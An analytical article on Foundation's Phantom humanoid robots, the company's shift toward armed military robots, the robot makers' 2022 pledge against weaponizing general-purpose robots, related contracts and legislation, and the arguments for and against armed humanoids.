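# Foundation's armed humanoid robots and the robotics industry's pledge against weapons

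## How Foundation moved from factory robots to military ones

Foundation Future Industries (Foundation) is a San Francisco company that makes humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like humans and meant to use spaces and tools made for people. Most firms in this young industry want to sell to factories, warehouses or households. Foundation also wants to sell to armies, and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, wants its robot, the Phantom, to carry weapons in war and eventually fire them. In October 2022, before Foundation existed, six other robot makers promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots, meaning mobile robots sold for many tasks and not designed for one fixed job such as carrying a gun.

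Foundation probably broke with that stance on weapons about a year after its founding in 2024, though journalists tend to date the break to the founding itself. The company first sought investment to build factory robots. Pathak had the military in mind as a customer from early on, but talk of arming the robots surfaced only in 2025.

### The founders and the Boardwalk purchase

Pathak started Foundation in the spring of 2024 with Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc. His earlier company, Synapse, an intermediary between banks and financial-technology firms, filed for bankruptcy that April, and by August an estimated $85 million of customer funds was missing, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. Pathak, who studied electrical engineering, presents robots as a return to his original ambition. He told Asplund in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of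 Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an interview for the research firm Sacra, that he had begun with software because nobody would fund the hardware company he had in mind.

LeBlanc brought the military background and the robotics experience. He had been a major in the US Marine Corps and had co-founded Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security robots, for which he raised $120 million, according to the biography that Hernández Dalas reposted in *From combat to space* (2025). Pathak fired him on 25 November 2026, and LeBlanc has sued, as Maxwell reported in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions* (2026). Sethi had run Tribe Capital, a venture capital firm that Foundation listed as a committed investor in its first pitch.

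A few months after its founding, Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics, a small company that had worked closely with the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The institute is a Florida research nonprofit known for its humanoid robots. The purchase gave Foundation part of its core technology. It also brought Foundation into military research before it had a robot of its own to deliver, since two of the government contracts that Foundation later described to WIRED had belonged to Boardwalk.

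### The Phantom MK-1 and its controls

According to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*, Foundation's first robot, the Phantom MK-1, stands 5 feet 9 inches tall (about 175 cm), weighs 175 pounds (about 80 kg) and carries up to 44 pounds (20 kg). Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道*, adds that it walks at up to 6.1 km/h and has 29 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. Accounts differ slightly on height and weight, and more on payload. Liu gives 40 kg for the two arms together, double the usual figure, and may be counting 20 kg for each arm. Foundation is developing a successor, the Phantom MK-2, which Pathak describes as 6 feet tall, 200 pounds and strong enough to pick up a person.

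A person can teleoperate the MK-1, which means controlling it from a distance and deciding what it does. In *Humanoid robots going to war?*, a reporter visiting Foundation uses a virtual-reality headset to make the robot punch, walk and dance.

Autonomy means that software makes them instead. Pathak explained the design to a BBC reporter, whose article Hiru News republished as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. The robot's AI system, Cortex, receives a goal that Foundation has trained it for, such as mapping the inside of a building. One part of Cortex, a "reasoning model", interprets the goal and draws up a plan. A broader "world model" predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's movements. Foundation trains that model on internet videos and on data from the robot's own handling of objects. During the BBC's visit, the robot was handling coloured children's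 blocks. Cameras in the helmet give a view in every direction, so the robot can adjust its movements as it goes. Pathak was describing what he intends the robot to do, which does not show that the MK-1 can map a building under fire.

In practice, Foundation wants to combine autonomy with teleoperation. Pathak told Asplund that the robot should work by itself until its model makes a mistake. A human operator then corrects it, and the company uses a recording of the correction to improve the model. He did not think a company could grow on teleoperation alone. A robot working round the clock would need three operators, one per shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 people. He was talking about customers such as car factories, but the calculation is much the same for an army, so any company that hopes to field thousands of robots has a strong reason to want more autonomy.

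An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A robot that only navigates by itself does not meet that definition. If an armed Phantom walked through a building unaided, picked out a figure in a doorway and then waited for a soldier elsewhere to approve the shot, it would be moving autonomously, but a person would still control its use of force. Pathak described roughly this arrangement to NewsNation, with AI flagging targets, charting paths and calculating trajectories while people made the final decision on weapons.

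### Selling to armies, handling weapons and firing them

Much of the argument over Foundation concerns three activities that journalists often run together under the name of military robots.

A *military sale* means supplying a robot to armed forces for any task, including an unarmed one, such as using a Phantom to fetch supplies or inspect equipment. The 2022 letter was a promise not to arm robots, so the difference between selling robots to a military and arming them matters for deciding whether Foundation has departed from it.

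*Weapon handling* means that a robot carries, loads or passes weapons without firing them at anyone. In May 2026 Foundation released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar, which *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) described as a slow and careful performance. The distinction between handling and firing can be hard to draw with a mortar, because many mortars fire when the loader drops the round down the tube.

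*Weaponization* means fitting or training a robot to use a weapon against people or targets. Pathak calls it "frontline weaponisation" and has in mind using the robots to search buildings, where the first soldier through a door runs a high risk of being shot. He told the BBC in June 2026 that Foundation's pilot with the US military covered handling weapons but not firing them. He also said that weaponization was part of the company's testing in Ukraine, but whether any such testing took place is disputed.

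### Events from 2024 to July 2026

- Spring 2024: Synapse files for bankruptcy. Pathak, Sethi and LeBlanc start Foundation.
- June 2024: General Motors rejects Foundation's claims, made to investors, of close ties and an imminent investment.
- August 2024: Pathak announces that Foundation has raised $11 million.
- Later in 2024: Foundation buys Boardwalk Robotics. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, gives the year.
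- April and May 2025: Foundation's planned dates for delivering its first robots, to a car manufacturer.
- October 2025: NewsNation presents the MK-1 as a robot for combat.
- February 2026: Foundation says that it has sent two MK-1 robots to Ukraine for tests, a claim that others dispute. The company also says that it is discussing a larger military role for its robots, possibly an armed one, with officials tied to President Trump, as Abdullahi reported in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026).
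- April 2026: Semafor reports a $24 million deal between Foundation and the Pentagon, which is also in dispute. Eric Trump, the president's son and by now an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser, promotes the robots on Fox Business.
- May 2026: Foundation releases the mortar footage. Its target for front-line deployment with the US military is 12 to 18 months away, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*.
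- July 2026: Pathak tells WIRED that Foundation is exploring "kinetic things", by which he means weapons, and will probably unveil something within a couple of months. Foundation and the chipmaker AMD announce that the MK-2 will run on AMD processors.

### When weapons entered the plan

The surviving material from 2024 appears to differ from the usual and simplest account of Foundation's launch, which Duncan gave in the Washington Post. He wrote that Pathak was looking for his next business and "settled on building humanlike robots with weapons", which made the 2024 launch "a radical step" in an industry whose leading firms had promised not to arm their products. Duncan was writing in August 2026, after the mortar video and months of public talk about robot soldiers.

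In June of that year, CNBC obtained the documents that Foundation was showing to investors, and NECN carried the story. The company's stated purpose was to "take over work that humans do in factories, warehouses and eventually homes," which are all civilian uses. The pitch was not very reliable, since General Motors denied much of what Foundation claimed about it there. A founder with plans for weapons might also have left them out of a document meant to raise money. The pitch is therefore good evidence of what Foundation was offering in 2024, but rather weak evidence of what Pathak privately intended.

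Pathak described his intentions more directly in his interview with Asplund. The transcript is undated, but he expected the first deliveries in April and May "this year", and Sacra's *Humanoids Win Through Factory Deployments* gives the year as 2025, so the interview must date from around the first months of 2025. Pathak listed the company's fields as logistics, defense and manufacturing. He already said defense set Foundation apart from its rival Figure, which he said had sworn it off. Asked why he had pursued the Pentagon, he replied that at the start "I only wanted to do defense."

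The reason Pathak gave was that he hoped one day to have robots build cities on other planets, and he thought the military was the best place for them to learn how. The remark, taken alone, seems to settle the matter in Duncan's favour, but this reason had nothing to do with combat, and Pathak did not mention weapons in his answer. When Foundation began talking to the Defense Department and doing some work for it, the first jobs on offer were in maintenance and logistics. Factories needed the same work done, so he decided to serve both markets.

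There is some reason to doubt even the claim that defense came first. Earlier in the same interview, Pathak recalled that before he started Foundation, he and a co-founder had toured many factories to see which jobs a robot could take over. He based his whole case for the humanoid shape on those visits. He argued that a robot needs two hands to carry a car bumper, and legs because wheeled robots turn too slowly in crowded spaces. He also argued that a factory whose workers in a given job all leave every year or two would rather replace them one at a time than spend 12 to 18 months refitting the building. This suggests that he did have some interest in industry, and he may have simplified the story when he retold it. In either version, though, the army appears as a customer for labour.

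Foundation was still pitching its robots for factories on 20 June 2025, when theCUBE's business technology interview *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries* (2025) covered "infinite labor" and repetitive factory work. By 23 October, NewsNation had introduced the MK-1 as a robot designed specifically for combat and described Foundation as "breaking ranks" with the companies that had pledged not to arm their robots. Pathak called the robots a "first line of defense" and compared future war to a video game. The robots were to start with reconnaissance and defensive operations, and later versions might carry weapons in attacks.

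A former employee's account fits these dates. The employee told Focal News, for *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), that Foundation turned toward defense over the course of 2025, that the change surprised some of the staff and that at least two people quit over it. "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said of the move into weaponry. The source is one unnamed person speaking about a year after the events, and "nobody" may well be an exaggeration. Still, the surprise suggests that those staff had not joined a company devoted to armed robots.

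The former employee's account and Pathak's are mostly compatible if military sales are distinguished from weaponization. Pathak was calling defense one of the company's main fields months before the shift the employee describes, but the employee said that what people disliked was weaponry. Foundation had inherited military research contracts along with Boardwalk in 2024. Engineers could have known about those contracts, and about the Pentagon's interest in maintenance and logistics, without expecting to work on an armed robot.

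Foundation appears to have sought military sales from its first year and to have adopted weaponization as a public aim between June and October 2025. Pathak may have had armed robots in mind earlier, as Duncan's account implies, but no known statement by him or the company from 2024 shows it. By the end of 2025 he had stopped treating weapons as a distant possibility and was defending them on principle. Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025), published on 17 December, listed "lethal weaponry" as part of what the Phantom was designed to carry. In the same article, Pathak said the idea that robots need not be weaponized "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't."

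## The robot makers' pledge against arming general-purpose robots

The best-known statement of the position Pathak dismissed is an open letter of 6 October 2022, "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". The six companies behind it argued that armed robots would endanger people and make the public lose trust in the industry. They were thinking mainly of private owners who strap guns to robots they have bought, so much of what they wrote about danger does not apply to an army. The argument about trust is the more serious challenge to Foundation because it applies to armies too.

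Boston Dynamics, the Massachusetts maker of the four-legged robot Spot and the humanoid Atlas, led the group. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid for warehouse work. ANYbotics of Switzerland and Unitree of China make four-legged robots, and Clearpath Robotics of Canada makes wheeled vehicles, many of them for researchers. Unlike the others, Open Robotics mainly produces free software, including the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many other robot makers build on. In 2022 the companies were worried mostly about four-legged robots, but they worded the pledge broadly enough to cover humanoids.

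### What led to the letter

Eight years earlier, on 13 August 2014, Clearpath had publicly backed the call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in a statement reproduced in Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots*. Ryan Gariepy, the company's co-founder and chief technical officer, promised that Clearpath would not make armed robots that "remove humans from the loop". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition against such weapons, believed Clearpath was the first company to make this promise.

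Clearpath, named for its original aim of building mine-clearing robots, kept its military clients but opposed autonomous weapons. Gariepy gave a technical reason in The New Atlantis (2015), saying that designers generally have to trade a robot's flexibility against its predictability and that he feared military needs would push them toward flexibility. Two years later, Clearpath Robotics (2017) announced that he was the first of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies to sign a letter urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons.

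In 2014 he objected to autonomy, not to guns. Clearpath's promise would have allowed a robot that waited for a person to approve each shot, which is roughly what Pathak described to NewsNation. The 2022 letter is stricter on this point, because its signatories objected to weapons on remotely operated robots as well as autonomous ones.

Guns on legged robots came to wide attention in 2021. The art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics Spot and let strangers control it over the internet. Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics promises not to make a Robocop* quotes the company's complaint that the project "fundamentally misrepresents Spot". That October, Ghost Robotics, an American rival, exhibited a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at the annual trade show of the Association of the United States Army. This is the closest precedent for what Foundation proposes, because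 a manufacturer was showing an armed robot to military buyers.

Amateurs followed in 2022 with videos of armed robots. *Robotics Firms Sternly Bid Customers Not to Weaponize their Products* (ArnoldIT, 2022) quotes a press report about a YouTube video of a robot dog shooting a gun at targets; Vice had covered the video that July. There were several such videos, and some explained how to fit the gun, according to *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022). Some of the robots came from companies that later signed the letter, and *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022) names Spot as one of these robots.

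The signatories blamed their "renewed urgency" on "a small number of people" and their "makeshift efforts". They did not mention Ghost Robotics or any army. It is hard to know whether they left the rifle out from tact or because they thought hobbyists were the bigger problem, but the choice affected the whole letter. It blames misuse on "untrustworthy people", and its examples are threats, intimidation and violations of civil rights, terms that do not naturally describe a battle.

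### What the companies promised

The six companies' central promise is not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or support others in doing so. They made no exception for government customers. A signatory that put a rifle on one of its robots for the US Army would break the pledge, even if a soldier controlled the trigger.

The promise also covers the software that the companies develop to make advanced robots work. Much of the difficulty of building a legged robot is getting it to walk over rubble without falling. Without this commitment, a company could in principle keep its own products unarmed while selling its walking software to an arms maker.

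The robot makers made more cautious promises about their customers. They pledged to review what buyers intend to do with the robots "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of someone arming them. They did not name any such features or set a date.

The companies also asked lawmakers to work with them to promote safe use of the robots and prohibit misuse. They called on everyone in robotics to make similar pledges not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons. Foundation has not signed the pledge, so it has broken no promise, but it has rejected the signatories' appeal to the whole field.

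The companies wrote in their pledge that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, took this to mean that they still saw a use for armed robots, just not in the hands of private citizens and companies. That reading seems to allow armies too much. The signatories only declined to criticize technologies that already existed in 2022, such as missile-carrying drones. Their promise about their own robots still applies, and the sentence does not clearly cover armed humanoids, which no army was using in 2022.

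The letter does not restrict military sales, and Boston Dynamics was open about wanting them. In *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*, published the same day, the company said it was committed to working with police and the military, and gave inspecting unexploded bombs as one use for Spot. Its *FAQ* says armed forces use its robots, "but only in non-weaponized applications" such as rescue and logistics. So Foundation's maintenance and logistics work for the Pentagon would not have put it at odds with the signatories.

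The pledge is less clear about robots that handle weapons. It refers to attaching weapons to robots, and a robot that drops rounds into a mortar has no weapon attached to it. The text does not settle whether such a robot is effectively weaponized because it is part of the mortar crew, or is doing the same job as a truck that brings up ammunition.

### The argument from harm

The signatories compressed their case about danger into a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

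1. Members of the public can buy these robots, which are becoming cheaper and easier to use.
2. The robots can get into places where people live and work and where earlier machines could not go.
3. Their operators can be far away, or can leave the robots to run by themselves.
4. Some of the people who obtain them will want to threaten or hurt others.
5. Adding weapons to such robots therefore creates new risks of harm.

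The companies did not explain why premise 3 matters. Presumably it matters because a remote attacker has less to fear from the victim and the police.

The argument is sound when applied to private misuse, though it was partly a forecast. When the Massachusetts House debated a ban on armed robots in May 2026, Representative Michael Day cited two recent cases, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). Police had caught a Tennessee man preparing to attack an electrical substation with a drone bomb, and a court had just sentenced an Arizona teenager who planned to use an explosive on a drone at a pride parade. These cases are good evidence for premise 4. But both men chose flying drones, which is unsurprising given that Spot cost just under $75,000 when it went on general sale in 2020. Legged robots probably added little danger in 2022,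 but would add more as they became cheaper.

Premise 1 mostly does not apply to armies, because they do not let the public buy or borrow their weapons. Premise 4 depends on the army, and the signatories had declined to dispute the means states use to defend themselves. Premises 2 and 3 still hold, but they describe what a military buyer would be paying for. Whether sending a Phantom into a building instead of a soldier is worse for a family hiding inside depends on who decides to shoot and how much they can see, and the letter does not address either.

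The signatories could have made a stronger argument, but did not. A company that arms a humanoid for an army has to work out how the robot will hold the gun, absorb the recoil and aim. If the company sells the same model to factories, a thief, a dishonest employee or an enemy who captures an armed robot could transfer much of that work to a robot that anyone can buy. The promise about software suggests that the companies may have had a similar worry. The argument applies more to Foundation than to a specialist arms maker, since Foundation has pitched the Phantom to both markets. The risk depends on how different the military and civilian versions turn out to be, and a company could reduce it by keeping the weapons software separate.

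### The argument from trust

The other argument concerns what armed robots do to everybody else's robots:

1. Mobile robots will bring large benefits as co-workers and companions.
2. People will only accept them in those roles if they trust them.
3. Weapons on some robots reduce trust in robots generally, including unarmed ones from other makers.
4. Arming robots therefore puts the benefits at risk.

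Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, stated the second premise in comments published with the letter in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). He said that for society to accept the technology broadly, "the public needs to know they can trust it." The company was already concerned about trust in 2020, when Spot went on sale online. Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, told the Associated Press in a story carried by NDTV that the main goal was "to make sure people trust robots." He added that the company had turned away a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house, which must have been to protect Spot's image, since a haunted house endangers nobody.

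Footage of a humanoid shooting its way through a house could put people off having one in their own home, whether the robot belongs to a hobbyist or the Marine Corps. If anything, a military robot would do more damage to the public's view of humanoids, since more people would see it. Foundation would collect the military revenue, while another company, such as Agility, might lose a warehouse contract because the workers did not want a humanoid near them. That is why the signatories appealed to the whole industry as well as making a promise themselves.

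Premise 3 is the weak point, because the companies offered no survey or other evidence for it. Its best support is a case Ventresca recounts from 2021, when the New York Police Department cancelled a $94,000 lease for Spot, an unarmed robot, after a public outcry over privacy and aggressive policing. This shows that people can turn against a robot because of the state agency using it, and that the maker can lose business. However, it was only one lease, and the protesters objected to police patrolling their own city. Robots used by soldiers abroad might not provoke the same reaction. The cancellation also does not seem to have done Boston Dynamics lasting harm, since the company now reports thousands of robots at work and hundreds of customers.

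The public might regard an armed Phantom as a separate product, as it regards a tank, or as evidence of what any humanoid might do. People use cars and satellite navigation even though armies use both, but they don't expect a car to act on its own judgment in their homes. They seem more likely to judge all humanoids by an armed one while humanoids are new and most people have only seen them in videos. That is a guess, and it could change once humanoids are common.

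### How Boston Dynamics enforces its ban

Of the six companies, Boston Dynamics has published the most detailed rules. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the December 2025 version, prohibits buyers from using the robot as a weapon, to frighten or hurt people or animals, or "to enable any weapon". The last phrase probably rules out handling weapons, a question the letter left open, because a Spot that loaded a mortar, as a Phantom did in Foundation's footage, would be enabling a weapon.

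A buyer who breaks the rule loses the warranty. The software license ends immediately, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The contract normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a buyer who arms Spot loses that protection and must also cover claims from anyone the robot injures. Boston Dynamics says it will also no longer update, service, repair or replace the robot.

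Boston Dynamics has more power over robots it leases than over those it sells, because it still owns them. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) lets it inspect a leased Spot on ten days' written notice. After a breach, it may repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process".

Some of the rules are preventive. Boston Dynamics checks each purchase request against the US government's lists of barred people and entities. Before receiving their first Spot, American police forces must publish a policy on its use that covers weaponization, among other things. Buyers also agree to follow the company's ethical principles, which extend the ban to "autonomous targeting systems". Using an unarmed Spot to pick out targets for a gun would therefore violate those principles, although the 2022 letter does not mention targeting.

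These measures should work fairly well on customers who want a continuing relationship with the manufacturer. A police department cannot easily run a robot that nobody will repair, and an army in peacetime is unlikely to plan around a weapon that the supplier might switch off. The measures are weaker against a private owner who buys a used Spot and does not care about the warranty. Checks against the government lists will not identify a buyer with a clean record and bad intentions. A company can disable a robot only if it can connect to it, so an owner who kept the robot offline might avoid that penalty for as long as it kept working.

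### The Massachusetts bill

The signatories asked for laws because they knew contracts would not be enough. The most advanced attempt so far is in Massachusetts, Boston Dynamics' home state, where Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a bill against armed robots in September 2023 with the company's support (Wessling 2023, *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*). The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, also backed it, mainly out of concern about the police. That version died at the end of 2024 (BillTrack50 2024, *MA H4832*). The sponsors tried again, and in July 2025 Kelly Peterson, a lawyer for Boston Dynamics, testified in favor alongside two industry groups (Wessling 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*).

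The current text of the bill, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, own or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. It covers both flying drones and ground robots. A first offense would carry 18 months to five years in custody, and a fourth at least ten years. People could also sue for damages. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in immediate danger, but would have to report each use.

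The bill's exemptions matter most for a company like Foundation. The bill would not apply to the Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard, or a defense company whose robot fell within its contract with the department or a waiver from the state's attorney general. If Foundation were based in Massachusetts, it could arm a Phantom under a Pentagon contract that called for it, but it would need a waiver to arm one on its own initiative to show to generals in the hope of winning a contract. Like the letter, the bill leaves governments' own weapons alone, but it is more lenient because it would let a company arm robots for the Pentagon, whereas the signatories, who wanted the bill, promised not to arm theirs for anybody.

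The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and it went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee the next day. The law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), written in July, gave it a realistic chance of becoming law before the formal session closed on 31 July, but it did not become law by then. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed the bill in the committee on 2 September, and the latest announcements in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Press Room*, as of 3 December, are about other matters. The bill could in theory still pass before the two-year session ends, but it looks likely to fail as its predecessor did.

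California came closer to enacting a similar bill. According to Mintz, both chambers of its legislature unanimously approved one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict the police too much. On 30 November 2026, four years after the letter, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that there were still no laws protecting Americans from armed police robots. He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants such laws.

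### Objections to the pledge

Critics called the pledge too narrow within a day of its publication. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had welcomed Clearpath's statement in 2014, said the pledge appeared to cover only advanced-mobility general-purpose robots and their software, and that it "does not rule out future cooperation" with armed forces. Both points are correct, but the companies had never offered to avoid working with armed forces, and Boston Dynamics said so the day the pledge was published.

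The pledge does not define "general-purpose", which leaves a loophole. A signatory could design a new robot around a gun, call it special-purpose and claim to have kept its word. The promise about software partly closes this loophole, because a company that took it seriously could not reuse the walking software from its general-purpose robots. The loophole does not help Foundation's defenders, because Foundation has offered its robot both for car factories and for clearing buildings, which makes it general-purpose by any sensible definition.

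The charge of self-interest is partly true, and the signatories hardly hid it, since their argument about trust is about keeping a market. Boston Dynamics had also benefited from military funding, with a contract worth nearly $10 million from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in 2012. Hyundai now owns 80 percent of the company, and the campaign has drawn attention to another Hyundai business, Hyundai Rotem, which develops tanks and uncrewed weapon systems. It is fair to ask how strongly a corporate group that sells armed machines objects to them.

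A company's promise may be easier to believe when the company also has a commercial reason to keep it. As long as Boston Dynamics makes its money from factories and warehouses, it stands to lose more from an armed Spot than it would gain. But this holds only while civilian customers are worth more than military ones. A robot maker that was short of money and was offered a military contract would find the argument from trust less persuasive. Clearpath's 2014 statement is somewhat less vulnerable to this pressure, since Gariepy said explicitly that the company was putting its ethics ahead of "potential future revenue".

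The pledge is weakest on enforcement. The signatories set up no body to monitor compliance and agreed on no penalty for breaking it. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, Open Robotics acknowledges that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to keep ROS out of weapons, because it gives the software away under licenses that allow almost any use. It can still refuse to contribute its own labor and expertise to weaponization, and has promised to do so.

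Unitree had a more embarrassing problem, because shortly before the letter came out, an exhibitor at a Russian arms fair unveiled a robot dog, apparently a modified Unitree, with a grenade launcher on its back. The Independent's *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs* found no apparent safeguard in the company's robots against such conversions. Unitree may not have known about this one. But its robots were cheap and widely available, which is the source of the danger according to the letter, and signing did not recover the robots it had already sold.

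The companies conceded the point, writing that their commitment alone was "not enough to fully address these risks". Boston Dynamics explains that it hoped a joint letter would push lawmakers to act. Legislation is a reasonable answer to hobbyists and criminals, because a law like the Massachusetts bill could punish them. It does little about a company that never signed the pledge and wants to sell armed robots to its own government. Massachusetts lawmakers, with Boston Dynamics' support, have written an exemption for that case, so the signatories can only try to persuade such a company.

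## Foundation's case for armed humanoids, and the objections

Pathak and LeBlanc gave five main reasons for arming humanoids. They argued that robots should take the risks soldiers now take, that China and Russia will arm robots whatever American companies do, that a robot on the ground can be more precise than an air strike, that a large robot force would deter war, and that a robot with a human shape can use the doors, vehicles and weapons armies already have. The first four reasons, if they are good ones, support armed robots of any shape. Only the last is a reason for an army to buy a Phantom instead of an armed robot on tracks, and the experience of Ukraine counts against it more than against the others.

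### Taking soldiers' risks

LeBlanc, who went on more than 300 combat missions as a Marine, told TIME magazine there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers." His remarks appear in The Independent's *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a Ugandan magazine's reprint of the TIME article. Put together with what Pathak has said, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers die doing jobs such as going first into a building where enemies may be waiting.
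2. A robot could do some of these jobs.
3. Losing a robot is far less bad than losing a person.
4. An unarmed robot would not be enough, because the enemies would stay hidden from it.
5. So armies should send armed robots in first.

Premise 1 is clearly true. A roboticist who knows Foundation told WIRED anonymously that the first entry through a door is "where soldiers still die". The roboticist gave the example of Fallujah, Iraq, where American troops went door to door among 10,000 buildings.

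Premise 4 comes from Pathak's interview with Koetsier for *Terminator?*, a podcast episode from Thanksgiving 2025. Pathak said enemies would not expose themselves to a "docile" robot, so whatever enters first has to be deadly. But an unarmed robot that walked through a house with its cameras on would still show the soldiers outside a good deal about the rooms and anyone in plain view. Pathak is right that a hidden gunman could wait for the soldiers, which is some reason to arm the robot, but reconnaissance alone would remove part of the risk.

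The main objection is that countries will go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers are at risk. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, told TIME that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar point about autonomous weapons in the BBC article on Hiru News. TIME gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The US Navy would hesitate to send a crewed ship through it, but might send an uncrewed submersible, and China might sink a submersible more readily than a ship with sailors aboard. Each side would then have taken a step it would otherwise have avoided, and the two could end up at war.

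Body armor and field hospitals also reduce a side's losses in war, and hardly anybody wants soldiers to go without them. So the objection can't be decisive by itself, and a lot depends on how many more wars the robots would lead to. If robots halved a country's military deaths in each war but the country fought twice as many wars, its soldiers would be no safer overall, and the people living where it fought would be much worse off. Neither Foundation nor its critics have offered real numbers. The worry seems most serious for a country that can choose its wars, as the United States often can, and least serious for one resisting an invasion, like Ukraine.

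LeBlanc answers that once both sides use robots, war "becomes an economic conflict", which he considers an improvement. Collin Otis of Scout AI, which builds AI for military vehicles and drones, expects machines to fight machines until one side clearly wins. He thinks the losing nation would then surrender because fighting on with people would be catastrophic. This seems optimistic, since Ukraine has fought on into a fifth year even though Russian strikes on its energy system have left people without heat. LeBlanc also expects attacks on morale, such as those strikes, to be all that is left once people leave the battlefield. He prefers them to firebombing, but they leave civilians without heat, so some of the danger he wants to spare soldiers would pass to civilians.

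### Keeping up with China and Russia

Pathak told Duncan that American companies could not simply decide against weaponizing robots, because "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it." He also said in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* that anyone who builds a utopia has to be able to defend it.

The prospect of rivals arming humanoids justifies Foundation's plans only if those robots would give them an advantage that the United States would need its own humanoids to offset. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which advises on humanoids and runs a marketplace for them, told the BBC it was "fanciful" to think that China could fight effectively with them over Taiwan today, though he said that might change in another five or ten years. If humanoids prove to be poor weapons, rivals that buy them will have wasted their money, and cheap drones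 might be the best defense even against effective ones.

There is also the moral question of whether a rival's conduct can justify one's own. I think the answer depends on why someone objects to armed robots.

The signatories of the 2022 pledge objected mainly to the consequences of arming robots, including the loss of public trust. If videos of armed Chinese humanoids were already everywhere, an American company's refusal would do much less to preserve that trust, so Pathak's argument has some force against the signatories. It has less against someone who thinks the act is wrong in itself. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the idea of robots taking human lives "morally repugnant", an objection that applies whether or not other armies use them. Countries do sometimes hold to such a limit alone. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023 and did not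 resume production after accusing Russia in 2024 of using a choking agent in Ukraine. However, Guterres was speaking about autonomous weapons, so his objection may not cover a Phantom that fires only when a person approves the shot.

A Chinese company could make the same argument about Foundation. Van Rooijen's solution to this kind of escalation is international rules, but the escalation does not seem to bother Pathak much. He told TIME that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing" because it makes everybody innovate quickly, and that he wants China, America and everyone else to have humanoid robots. He may have meant robots in general, not armed ones. Still, his comments are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese robots are a danger and that American companies must hurry to match them.

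### Precision compared with an air strike

Pathak's third argument is humanitarian. He told Koetsier that an army that wants to reach someone in a building without risking its soldiers can only "take down the entire building". His alternative, quoted in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026), is to have humanoids walk in and "go directly to the target" once they can reason and adapt well enough. According to *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, the Cypriot outlet Politis' summary of a Euronews report, he also said that a bomb would be a cheaper way to cause mass destruction and that humanoids only make sense where a mission requires precision.

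Whether this would save lives depends partly on what the army would have done without the robot. Besides bombing a building, it could send in a drone, surround the building and wait, or leave it alone. The Independent reports that Ukrainian drones can already fly through a window to kill a particular person. A robot with a rifle would probably kill fewer bystanders than a bomb, but it might kill more than a siege. If raids became easier, commanders might also order them against people they would never have bombed a building to reach.

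Pathak also treats confining harm to the target and identifying the right target as the same kind of precision. A bomb that lands exactly where the pilot aimed it can still kill the family next door with its blast. A rifle avoids most of that problem, but somebody then has to pick out the right person in a dark or smoky room. TIME gives the example of a child running forward with open scissors, whom a person would immediately recognize as little threat but a machine might not. Robert Griffin, a roboticist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, told the BBC that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. A human operator would do better, but would see through the robot's cameras over a radio link that an enemy could jam.

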